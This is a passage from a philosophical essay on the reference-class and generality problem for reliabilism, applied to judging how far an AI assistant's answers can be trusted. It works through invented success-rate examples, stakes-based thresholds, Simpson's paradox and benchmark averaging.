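Another difficulty is that many parameters vary continuously. If the exact contrast of the image matters, hardly any two acts of seeing belong to the same type. Like Kampa, Lyons thinks a type with one actual member can still be reliable, but he also suggests using ranges of values. But the width of the ranges affects the success rate, and psychology may not determine how wide they should be.

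### Which inputs to count

A process's reliability depends partly on where people use it, so identifying the process doesn't determine its reliability. A process might work well beside certain rocks and badly a few feet away. Lyons separates the theory of process types, which identifies the thing that is reliable, from the theory of environments, which determines where it has to succeed. Reliabilists disagree about which environment to use. Some choose the one in which the believer uses the process, and others choose normal conditions or the conditions for which the process was designed.

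The separation helps with the well-known example of Henry, who looks at a real barn, unaware that nearly everything nearby that looks like a barn is only a painted front. Most philosophers judge that his belief is justified, though it isn't knowledge. If the type were "believing that something is a barn because it looks like one," it would be unreliable in that region. On Lyons's scheme, the type is closer to recognizing artifacts by their shape, which Henry also does with silos, tractors and staplers, so the fake barns hardly affect its success rate.

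Buijsman restricts the range of inputs because he thinks finer process types can't solve some cases. The vision model that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow misclassified 97% of possible vehicle poses. Yet it runs the same algorithm on every picture, and a user who sees only its output goes through the same mental steps each time. Lyons's parameters therefore don't separate the good cases from the bad ones.

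Buijsman proposes counting a system's successes only over inputs similar to the actual one. He discusses software that classified people's gender from photographs, with an accuracy of around 99% for white men and only 65.3% for the group on which it did worst. If the photograph shows a white man, the relevant range consists mainly of similar faces. He also restricts the range by content, so if a system reports a hammer, one should count the cases in which it reported a hammer and those in which it should have. Finally, the system's success must not be an accident, and its training can help to meet this condition.

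He can handle the case of the person who multiplies by adding, because he chooses the range without looking at the success rate and requires the range to be reasonably large. Even with only the numbers from 1 to 3, adding gives the right product for just one of the nine pairs.

It is harder to say what makes two inputs similar. Buijsman mentions formulas that measure the distance between inputs, but someone has to choose the features and their weights. Two questions about medicines could be similar in wording, in the chemistry of the drugs or in how often doctors prescribe them. Each measure places different past questions close to the new one, so choosing a measure raises the reference class problem again.

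Restricting the class by content also has a surprising effect on probabilities. In the invented record, the assistant answered 13 of 20 questions about drug interactions correctly. Suppose the answers break down as follows.

| Assistant's answer | The medicines interact | They don't interact |
|---|---|---|
| "They interact" | 4 | 2 |
| "They don't interact" | 5 | 9 |

The assistant now answers that two medicines don't interact. Buijsman's rule counts the 14 cases in which the assistant gave that answer and the 2 in which it should have but didn't. The assistant was right in 9 of these 16 cases, or 56%. But the user knows which answer she received, so she should count only the 14 cases, in which the assistant was right 64% of the time. The two false alarms are a weakness of the assistant, but they don't make "they don't interact" less likely to be true. The wider range is therefore better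 for rating the assistant than for estimating the probability that this answer is correct.

### A language model as a process

Lyons wrote about human minds, so extending his scheme to a language model takes some guesswork. A language model is a network with fixed numerical weights. It uses them to assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats the procedure. The same weights and arithmetic produce answers about tax law, poetry and drug interactions. If this procedure is the algorithm, all the assistant's answers belong to one type with a success rate of 92%, which is the no-distinction problem. But the exact pattern of activity inside the network is different for almost every question, so classifying answers by that pattern comes close to the single-case problem.

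The test of mechanisms might pick out a class in between. If engineers could disable the assistant's recall of drug facts without affecting its arithmetic, that would be a reason to treat the two as separate algorithms. Whether a network divides this neatly is an empirical question, and the divisions might not match familiar subjects such as medicine and law.

Some features of an AI system fit the scheme fairly well. Retrieving a document or using a calculator adds steps, so an answer produced with either comes from a different algorithm than one from the weights alone. The length of the model's reasoning before it answers resembles the time a person spends searching for a counterexample. It is a good candidate for a parameter because it can affect answers on any subject. The degree of randomness in picking each piece of text resembles the noise that drunkenness adds to a person's thinking.

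The user's prompt may include both content and parameters. The names of the two medicines are what Lyons calls "mere content," as is the difference between a dog and a cat. But the prompt's length, the amount of irrelevant text or an instruction to double-check could affect answers on every subject, so these might be parameters.

It is less clear whether the requirement of a law carries over. Psychological laws apply to people in general, but a regularity about reasoning length might hold for one version of a model and disappear with the next update. The parameters would then have to be relative to a version, and a record that mixes versions or settings would mix types.

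Under the scheme, the preferred class for the question about two medicines is answers given with a document open, in any field, which have a success rate of 95%. The 65% rate for drug interactions doesn't count unless some general variable explains it, such as how often the relevant facts appeared in the model's training text. This may be acceptable in a theory of justification, but the user shouldn't disregard the 65% rate just because nobody has identified the variable behind it.

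We also have to decide where the process begins and ends. If it includes only the user's thinking, the type is roughly "believing what the assistant outputs," and the assistant's settings are irrelevant unless they affect her thinking. If it also includes the model, the settings matter a great deal. Buijsman's argument against finer types depends on this choice, because he considers only variables that affect the user's mind. A sideways bus might affect the model's processing in a lawlike way, so if the model is part of the process, the vehicle's pose, or whatever trace it leaves in the network, might be a parameter after all.

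### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, draws the boundary wider still, to include the technical, social and scientific setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm. In his theory, computational reliabilism, people judge an algorithm's reliability by three kinds of indicator. The first is technical performance, such as error rates and checks against real data. The second is whether it makes proper use of scientific concepts and expert knowledge. The third is how it fares in public and scientific debate, including attempts to replicate its results.

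Durán's chapter *Beyond transparency* explains why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. Durán puts its accuracy at about 95%. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photos. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network didn't take into account. Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing its classifications.

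A reliabilist who cares only about success rates could reach the same conclusion more simply. The 95% is a rate for one collection of photos, and Durán wonders whether it would hold up in a larger and more diverse one. His other main example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, also concerns the range of cases. Watson recommended cancer treatments and did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. A hospital in Seoul that relied on the American record would have used the wrong reference class.

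The indicators don't provide a rule for choosing a class. Durán lets their importance vary with the context and with the practices of the people involved, and he leaves open what to do when they conflict. Conee and Feldman objected to the same freedom in Schmitt's five constraints. The indicators are more useful as evidence. A good validation study, for example, can support the claim that an algorithm is reliable over an already specified range of cases.

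### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that no reliabilist theory can handle rare, egregious errors by algorithms. Suppose a face-recognition system has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then places an innocent person at a crime scene. A single error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be reason enough to stop treating the system as reliable.

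Durán illustrates the worry with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included a module from the Ariane 4. The module had to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one, and the value was too large to fit. The software had worked properly until then, so nothing in its record indicated that it would fail.

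His reply distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is bad luck and doesn't discredit the algorithm. To find out whether an error is random, one can run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic.

This test is weak for a language model whose answers vary from run to run. Suppose an assistant gives the same dangerous answer to a question in 30% of runs. After the first bad answer, a single rerun will miss the error 70% of the time, and a real weakness will look like bad luck. Five reruns raise the chance of seeing the error again to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

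Durán attributes systematic errors to an inadequate, incorrect or missing indicator. If people tested a face-recognition system on bare faces and then used it on travelers in masks, their evidence was inadequate for the new conditions. They should suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone improves the system. Wu and Zhang relied on an incorrect indicator, because they treated accuracy as a substitute for a theory of crime. NarxCare, which looks for patients who may be misusing drugs, lacked an indicator. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. In such cases, Durán wants doctors and other experts to scrutinize the output and overrule it if necessary.

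In most of these examples, the serious error exposes a class of cases, such as masked faces or pet owners, with its own success rate. This partly answers Humphreys's challenge, since one failure may barely change the overall rate and still be strong evidence that the algorithm is unreliable for cases of that kind. The answer is incomplete because a success rate counts a misspelled name and a false accusation equally. A reliabilist can say that the accusation matters more because it does more harm, but then something besides reliability determines whether people should use the system.

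Setting aside the bad cases can also become an excuse, because any source is reliable if one may exclude the cases it gets wrong. BenevolentAI's system identified an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for Covid-19, but the drug can harm people with weak immune systems. Durán thinks the system remains reliable "for all cases excluding immunodeficient patients." This exclusion is reasonable because doctors can identify these patients before treating them, which meets Salmon's restriction on dividing a class.

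### Reliable but easily wrong

Even a high success rate in a suitable class might not make a source trustworthy. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is usually right but argues that trusting it doesn't give people knowledge. In his view, trust in a source requires safety, meaning that the source could not easily have been wrong. For example, few people would trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails to open every time.

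His other example is a lottery. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, because her belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, since the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard compares generative AI to the parachute because it sometimes presents false statements as fact and even invents sources for them. When a user points out the error, the system usually withdraws the statement at once. He takes this as a sign of indifference to truth rather than confusion or deceit. He adds that people can still gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for its output.

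However, "generative AI" is a very broad type. An answer that a model copies from an open document and a reference that it produces from memory can go wrong in different ways, and one may be much safer than the other. As part of his evidence, Pritchard cites a 2019 study for the claim that tiny changes to an image can lead a system to misdescribe it. Buijsman cites the same study as evidence about computer vision models. The study doesn't measure how easily a system might misreport a document it reads.

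Safety also depends on which situations count as close to the actual one, so it raises the same difficulty as Buijsman's appeal to similar inputs. The philosopher Timothy Williamson's version of safety rules out any false belief in a close case, while Buijsman requires only a high success rate over a range that may be wider.

For someone deciding whether to act, fragility matters mainly as evidence of how a source will do when conditions change. A parachute that nearly fails every time may do much worse in slightly different weather, so its 99% record is a poor guide to the next jump. But if the user knew that the assistant was right 99% of the time under exactly her conditions, learning that each correct answer could easily have been wrong would give her no reason to lower that figure, even if Pritchard is right that her belief in the answer wouldn't count as knowledge.

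### "AI" as a single source

Researchers who test AI systems often describe their source just as broadly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers evaluating language models, dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited (95% interval 47.3–57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the particular models tested.

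They describe a hypothetical study that gives medical cases to GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract says language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads it may reasonably conclude that no such model can diagnose patients, though the study tested only one model in one configuration. This is the no-distinction problem again, because that model and a far more capable one get the same reliability rating when both are classed as "AI".

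The tested models also tend to be weaker than the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5. An average for "AI" taken from these papers would therefore understate what the best systems could do at the time.

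Readers often can't find a narrower class because the papers leave out the necessary details. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclose whether it was on. Only 18.4% of full texts give the date of the evaluation. Small differences in configuration can add up. If each of nine settings left a system with 90% of its capability, and their effects were independent, it would retain only 39% (0.9⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor note that independence is a simplification, since a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another.

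They didn't repeat any of the studies with better models, so some of the broad conclusions may still be true. As a remedy, they propose a 13-item checklist on which authors would record details such as the model version and its settings. The checklist would help readers construct narrower classes, but readers would still have to decide which of the recorded details matter for the answer they are assessing.

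## Choosing the class by ordinary categories, context and stakes

Alston and Lyons looked for the relevant type in the believer's mind. Other philosophers leave the choice to the people who judge the belief. Perhaps people all choose the same everyday description, such as "vision" or "glancing", even without a rule for choosing one. Such descriptions had seemed unpromising because there are so many of them and no such rule.

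### The basic level

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues studied how people name things that belong to several nested categories. Someone who sees a labrador could call it an animal, a dog or a labrador, but will almost always say "dog." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study in which 530 to 533 of 540 responses gave the same middle-level word for an object. Psychologists call this middle level the basic level. People also recognize objects faster at this level, and young children use basic-level names earlier.

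Rosch explained this as a trade-off between having few categories and having informative ones. People can infer almost nothing about an object from knowing that it is furniture. If they know it is a chair, they can infer that it has legs, a seat and a back, and learning that it is a kitchen chair adds little. The basic level is therefore the broadest level at which people can list a cluster of shared attributes.

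*A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson 2016) applies this rule to ways of forming beliefs. "Perceiving" suggests no particular attributes. "Seeing" suggests that the object is close, that nothing opaque is in the way, and that the process is reliable enough for most purposes. "Seeing clearly" adds only that the process is reliable enough for science or a court. So Olsson expects most people to describe someone who looks at a tree in daylight as simply seeing a tree, and to judge the process reliable.

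Olsson reads Conee and Feldman as holding that a type stands out only if somebody has mentioned it, so that people who hear no description will disagree about the type and its reliability. He disputes this with everyday cases. If a woman looks up from an encyclopedia and says that the way she just learned the structure of gold is reliable, few people would object, though she hasn't named a type. Conee and Feldman didn't require the type to be mentioned, since they allowed that a speaker might have an unspoken one in mind, but they did deny that ordinary situations make any one type stand out.

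Olsson proposed an experiment to settle this. Two groups would watch about twenty film clips in which a character comes to believe something. One group would say whether each belief was justified, and the other whether the character had acquired it in a reliable way. If members of the first group agreed with one another and members of the second didn't, people's concept of justification would probably not be a concept of reliability.

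His colleague Martin Jönsson reported three experiments along these lines in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two free-naming studies, participants described in their own words how a character in a clip had reached a belief. They tended to choose the same verbs, and according to Olsson, the agreement was 100% for some clips. In the third experiment, judgments about how reliable these processes were correlated very strongly with judgments about whether the beliefs were justified. Jönsson designed the work so that the order of the examples couldn't produce the result. Olsson notes that Goldman adopted this solution to the generality problem in 2014.

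People do seem to agree, but Rosch's rule may not be the reason. Jönsson (2015), in *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, found that these verbs don't form neat hierarchies the way words for furniture do, and that people associate few attributes with them. Olsson's proposal depends on both a hierarchy and a list of attributes, so Jönsson considers it only partly confirmed.

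### Why agreement isn't enough

Even if everyone agrees on a type, it may include beliefs that differ in justification. Goldman raised a version of this problem in correspondence with Olsson. John sees a person across the room and believes it is Susan, but something partly blocks his view. His process is reliable if it is classed as seeing, but unreliable if it is classed as seeing something partly hidden. If he can see her face clearly, the obstruction is insignificant, and seeing something with an insignificant obstruction is reliable.

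Olsson revised his rule to deal with this. One first takes the most specific category anyone has brought up and checks whether it is reliable. The relevant type is then the broadest category that gets the same verdict. If Susan's face is visible, the type is "seeing," and if it isn't, the type is "seeing something partly hidden."

These verdicts are sensible, but the ordinary category no longer contributes to them. The most specific category determines whether the process is reliable, and the broader one is only a convenient name. This can give strange results in the invented record of 1,000 answers. Suppose the standard is 90% and the categories are all answers (92%), medicine (85%) and drug interactions (65%). The most specific category falls below the standard, so the relevant type is the broadest category that also falls below it, which is medicine. Then someone mentions that the assistant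 had a document open. The most specific category is now drug interactions with a document open, where both checked answers were correct. That meets the standard, so the relevant type becomes all answers. The verdict therefore depends on when people stop adding details, and Olsson says only that he expects them to stop soon.

Jönsson found that people who consider a kind of process reliable also tend to consider the resulting beliefs justified, but this correlation doesn't remove the difficulty either. A single reliability rating for seeing still runs into the no-distinction problem. Lyons points out that if the degree of justification depends on the degree of reliability, there must be at least as many types as there are degrees of justification, and a handful of everyday verbs is unlikely to supply enough. People can also agree about how reliable a process is and all be wrong.

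Olsson concedes that his account describes how people classify processes and doesn't provide a method for finding the correct type. That may be enough for his main purpose of defending reliabilism as an analysis of what people mean by "justified," but it is little help to the user who asked about two medicines. Her friends might all say that she "asked the assistant," which suggests the 92% rate, or that she "looked it up," which suggests the 95% rate for open documents. Neither phrase mentions drug interactions, where the assistant does worst. In a later paper, *A Dynamical Perspective on the Generality Problem* (2021), Olsson, Stephens, Tjøstheim and colleagues look for the type in the believer's own cognitive architecture and experience, which brings the question back to psychology.

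### Letting the context select the type

In 1995 the philosopher Mark Heller argued that no fixed rule determines the relevant type and that it is unreasonable to demand one. He observed that people use the word "reliable" without difficulty, even though the things they apply it to belong to many types. On this view, "reliable" is much like "tall." A man of six foot two is tall in most offices but short on a professional basketball team, and listeners usually know which comparison the speaker intends. Heller thought that the type is similarly determined by the context of the person judging a belief.

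Conee and Feldman accept that "reliable" depends on context, but they distinguish two ways it could. Context can set the standard for how often a process must succeed. It might also select the type of process that has to meet that standard. Only the second would solve the generality problem, and showing that standards vary doesn't show that context selects the type.

They grant that context sometimes selects a type. Suppose Jones says that he has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill in gear, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. He adds that only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But people rarely talk about knowledge this way. Jones's remark that Smith knows there is a maple nearby is true even though Jones hasn't listed any ways of forming beliefs and may not have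 thought of any.

A speaker can also have the wrong type in mind. Jones watches Smith get a brief glimpse of a bird in poor light and name its species. He assumes that she relied on the glimpse, so he says that she doesn't know what the bird is, but she recognized its song. Conee and Feldman conclude that Smith's justification depends on the process she actually used, whatever Jones was thinking.

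The best reply to the bird example is to give context a smaller role. Context could determine which differences matter, such as which sense Smith used and under what conditions, and the facts would then determine which type her process belongs to. Jones wants to know whether Smith can identify birds by the method she used, which was listening. Similarly, someone who says a boy is tall for his school class can be mistaken about which class he is in.

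The maple example needs a different reply. Olsson mentions in a footnote that reliabilists don't strictly need a unique type, as long as the candidates are all reliable or all unreliable. If every type Jones might plausibly have had in mind is reliable, his remark can be true without his choosing one. Goldman made a related point with the example of Henry, who watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. Henry can correctly call her method reliable even if he can't describe it in detail. That seems right while she keeps taking similar shots, but if she moves back to the halfway line, Henry has to decide whether the 80% figure still applies.

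So contextualism works well when the plausible types agree and much less well when they don't. They disagree about the user's answer, with rates on both sides of 90%. A patient reading a screen alone at the pharmacy has no conversation to settle which type applies, only her own interests. Contextualism also implies that one person could truly call her belief justified while another, in a different context, truly denied it.

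### How high a rate, and in which class

A person's interests include what she stands to lose if a source is wrong. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism has neglected these stakes and the people who use computer systems. Their main example is a rescue robot that emergency services can steer through a building to measure radiation. A police officer forms beliefs by reading the radiation map that the robot produces.

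Schmidt and Blatt argue that the process whose reliability matters includes the officer. The developers designed the map to detect radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead in a contaminated laboratory. An officer who understands this limitation will know when to distrust the map, but an untrained one won't. Similarly, a novice may take the on-screen label "door, 100%" to be beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

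They also argue that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when the ethical stakes are higher. This is a form of pragmatic encroachment, the idea that practical consequences affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. In a well-known example, you skip a long line at the bank on Friday because you remember that it opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would lead to a small fine, you seem to know that the bank will be open. If it would lead to disaster, you don't seem to know until you have checked the opening hours.

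Most users can't assess a complicated system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt call for an institutional division of labor, in which certifiers assess the system together with its users according to recognized standards. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the parts and the problems they foresee. Other people could usually trust the certifiers, at least in liberal democracies, where free speech helps expose misconduct.

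High stakes might raise the standard, which is the success rate a source needs, or they might change the type, which is the class in which we should measure that rate. The bank example supports only the first claim, because the probability that the bank opens on Saturday is the same in both versions and only the consequences of a mistake differ.

Suppose the assistant answers that the two medicines don't interact. For a curious reader, believing a wrong answer would mean a loss of 2 units, and checking it in a reference work would take effort worth 1 unit. A doctor about to prescribe both medicines would spend the same effort checking, but a wrong answer could put a patient in the hospital, a loss of 1,000 units. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct and *L* is the loss from a mistake, relying on the answer has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. This is less than the 1 unit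 of effort spent checking when *p* is above 1 − 1/*L*, which is 50% for the curious reader and 99.9% for the doctor.

| Class of past answers | Success rate | Curious reader (50%) | Prescribing doctor (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 92% | Rely | Check |
| Medicine | 85% | Rely | Check |
| Drug interactions | 65% | Rely | Check |
| Document open, any field | 95% | Rely | Check |
| Drug interactions, document open | 100% (2 of 2) | Rely | Rely, at face value |

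The two readers should act differently because a mistake has different consequences for each, even if both use the same class. Every class meets the curious reader's standard. Only the last class meets the doctor's, and it contains two answers. The test that required 29 correct answers in a row to support a rate of 90% would require about 3,000 to support the rate she needs. The choice of class matters when a reader's standard lies between the rates of the different classes, as it did for the user who needed 90%.

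If stakes also selected the class, one person could have two probabilities for the same answer. Suppose the doctor uses the 95% rate when she reads the answer at home out of curiosity and the 65% rate in her clinic, although she has learned nothing in between. At home she should be willing to pay 95 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the answer is correct. In the clinic she should be willing to sell it for 65 cents. If she did both, she would lose 30 cents whether or not the answer is correct.

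Doctors differ from curious readers in skill as well as in what they could lose, which is partly why stakes can still seem to select the class. Someone who believed every "they don't interact" answer in the earlier breakdown would be right 64% of the time (9 of 14). Suppose the doctor would spot 4 of the 5 mistakes and believe the other 10 answers. Then 90% of the answers she believed would be true. Her class is different because she forms her beliefs differently, and she would be in the same class if she were reading for fun. Schmidt and Blatt's point about the agent is therefore sound even if pragmatic encroachment is a mistake.

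High stakes also make it worth looking for a better class. Salmon was willing to leave a class undivided when checking a relevant feature would take too much trouble, and how much trouble is too much depends on the stakes. For example, the doctor might find out how well the assistant does on these two families of drugs. The new evidence would then change the class, and the stakes would only give her a reason to look for that evidence. If several classes still seem reasonable, she may prudently act on the lowest rate without having to believe it is the true probability.

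Schmidt and Blatt come closest to choosing the class on ethical grounds when they ask for success rates within particular social groups, for instance when a police robot detects people. But the natural requirement is that the system be good enough in every group. That means checking several classes, and it gives no reason to use any one class's rate as the probability for everyone.

### Choosing a class after seeing its rate

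If people could choose the class to suit their purposes, they would often choose one that gave the figure they wanted. A company selling the assistant would like to quote 95%, and a competitor would prefer 65%. Reliabilists face the same temptation, which Lyons calls cherry-picking, when they choose a process type.

Anyone who searches through enough classes can find one that, by chance, makes a source look more reliable than it is. Suppose a different assistant is right 85% of the time on every kind of medical question, and someone sorts 1,000 of its checked answers into 50 groups of 20, using features that make no difference to its accuracy. Each group has a 3.9% chance of containing only correct answers (0.85²⁰), but there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 50 groups does. A critic searching the same groups has a 67% chance of finding at least one with 13 or fewer correct answers,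 a rate of 65% or worse.

Fixing the class before seeing its rate prevents this. A seller who must name one group in advance has only a 3.9% chance of a perfect score. If she searches first, she can test the best group on 20 new answers, and she should expect only about 17 to be correct.

But people can often guess a rate before they see it. The assistant's developer might expect the assistant to do better when it can copy an answer from an open document, and so commit in advance to the class of answers given under that condition. Choosing a class early also doesn't make it sensible. Bishop's Paula could have announced at noon that she would judge all her beliefs by the success rate for the whole afternoon, but her optimistic beliefs about her future would still be unjustified.

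A class chosen late can also be a good choice. Suppose the doctor has decided to use the rate for medicine, then learns that the assistant's reference work omits herbal remedies, one of which she was about to prescribe. She should change the class, even though she chose the first one in advance. She can test her reason for choosing a class by asking whether it would still convince her if the class's success rate were different. The gap in the reference work would still convince her, unlike her wish to finish the prescription.

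The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theory of Goldman's, approved-list reliabilism, in which people first use track records to make mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes. They then judge a belief by whether its process is on one of the lists or strongly resembles something on it. Because the lists are made before the case comes up, people can't tailor them to it, though they could still be biased in judging what the process resembles.

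Certifiers could do something similar for AI systems by naming the classes and giving their reasons for each before testing, then publishing every rate. The company selling the assistant could then no longer advertise the 95% rate while hiding the 65% rate.

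## How domain, difficulty and novelty change the verdict on an AI answer

An overall success rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of questions, weighted by how often each kind comes up. Two people who ask different kinds of questions can therefore get very different success rates from the same AI system, even if both count its mistakes correctly.

### The mix of questions

Suppose an assistant answers 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly. If 10% of a user's questions are hard, its overall success rate for her is 94.2% (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60). If 60% are hard, the rate is 75.2%. The gap widens over a series of questions. If the questions are drawn independently, her chance of getting ten correct answers in a row is 55% with the first mix and 6% with the second.

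The average falls below 90% once more than 21% of the questions are hard. This matters to a clinic deciding whether to buy the assistant, but not to someone who knows her question is easy. She should expect a 98% chance of a correct answer, whatever else she asks that week. If she can't tell whether her question is easy or hard, her probability of a correct answer depends on how likely she thinks it is to be hard. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is hard, her probability of a correct answer is 94.2%.

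Published scores are averages of the same kind. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in English and Indian languages, uses the formula

overall accuracy = (*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …),

where each *n* is the number of questions on a subject and each *r* is the model's accuracy on that subject. The weights depend on how many questions the test contains on each subject, which may have little to do with what anyone wants to ask. Of the 3,471 English questions, Gemma4 31B answered 62.2% correctly and GPT-5.4 Mini 60.1%. But GPT-5.4 Mini did better in geography, political science and sports, so enough extra geography questions would have reversed the order. A different way of grading reverses it too. The figures above come from a language model acting as judge. When a program only looked for the exact reference answer in the text, Gemma4 scored 37.3% and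 GPT-5.4 Mini 37.8%.

A stranger reversal can occur when two models answer different mixes of questions.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97 of 100 (97%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 727 of 1,000 (72.7%) |
| Model B | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |

Model A is better on both easy and hard questions, but model B has a much higher overall rate of correct answers because 90% of its questions were easy. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could easily arise in real track records, since people tend to send their hardest questions to the model they think is strongest. The remedy is to apply both models' rates to the same mix of questions. On B's mix, A would get 94.3% right, against B's 91.5%. On A's mix, B would get only 63.5%.

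Narrower rates do not always give the better comparison. Suppose instead that both models answered the same 1,000 questions, and that the columns separate each model's confident answers from its hedged ones. Model A still has the higher rate in both columns, but B got 915 questions right and A got 727, so B is the better choice. A looks better in each column only because it hedged on so many questions that it could answer. To compare two models, one should therefore divide the questions by features that are settled before either model answers. A user who already has an answer from B can also consider whether B hedged.

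### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, bases a method for assessing AI systems on this dependence. The method uses an idea from software engineering, the operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the demands that users make on a system. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the demands that make the system fail. Two people running the same program can therefore have different failure rates if one often does something that triggers a fault and the other rarely does.

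For the same reason, counting faults is a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Similarly, Zhao points out that many benchmarks collect difficult tasks to expose weaknesses, so their scores don't estimate how often a particular user will meet those weaknesses.

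His main numerical example comes from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They gave models two reading tests, one with yes/no questions about short passages and one with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o got 90.9% on the first and 55.2% on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0% and 84.0%. They then varied the assumed share of high-school questions. Their method produces a range of probability distributions for each mix, but simple averages of the test scores show the effect of changing the mix.

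| Share of high-school questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

A user who needs 85% could rely on either model with the easiest mix, only on Sonnet with the middle one, and on neither with the hardest. These mixes are illustrations, since nobody measured what real users ask. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is also suspicious. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, got 82.0% on the same test, so the low score may reflect the set-up more than GPT-4o's reading ability. The arithmetic is sound either way, but a buyer shouldn't treat the table as a verdict on GPT-4o.

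Zhao adds that users differ in how they phrase a question as well as in what they ask. He cites an earlier study in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by as much as 76 percentage points. An assessor would therefore need to know how often users choose each wording. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao wants a reliability claim to name the users, the service and its version, the failures that count and the required level of confidence. In his invented example, a company will accept a customer-support system only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure. The failure rate estimated from tests is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the system.

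Zhao offers this as a research program and hasn't tested it as a whole. His arithmetic is hard to dispute, but "user-specific" is a slightly misleading name for the result, because a user is one more reference class. A doctor may ask one mix of questions in her clinic and another at home, and two strangers with the same mix, phrasing and requirements would have the same failure rate. The doctor's profile is the right guide to how often she will meet errors over a year, but it helps with a particular question only to the extent that she can't say anything more specific about that question.

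### Domain

The most obvious specific feature of a question is often its subject. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Someone who chose between them by the index would have missed a large difference in this kind of work.

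These percentages are shares of grading items met, not of tasks completed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from an earlier round, explains that a score is the share of items met on a grading list for human employees, and that a task scoring below 100% would need revision. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 65% per item but 0% per finished task. High rates per item can mean low rates per task. If a task had ten independent items, a model that met 82% of items would complete only 14% of tasks.

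The choice of tasks also affects the average. The October round covered a small sample of 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong and her colleagues had also removed a basic chart-making task, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. That makes sense if the aim is to track what AI can't yet do. But the average then leaves out work the models already do well, so a manager can't use it to estimate how much of Epoch's total work the models could take over.

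Other comparisons give a different order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor had a similar profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch index but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks alone. A company that wants help with programming should look at the software results rather than the overall average.

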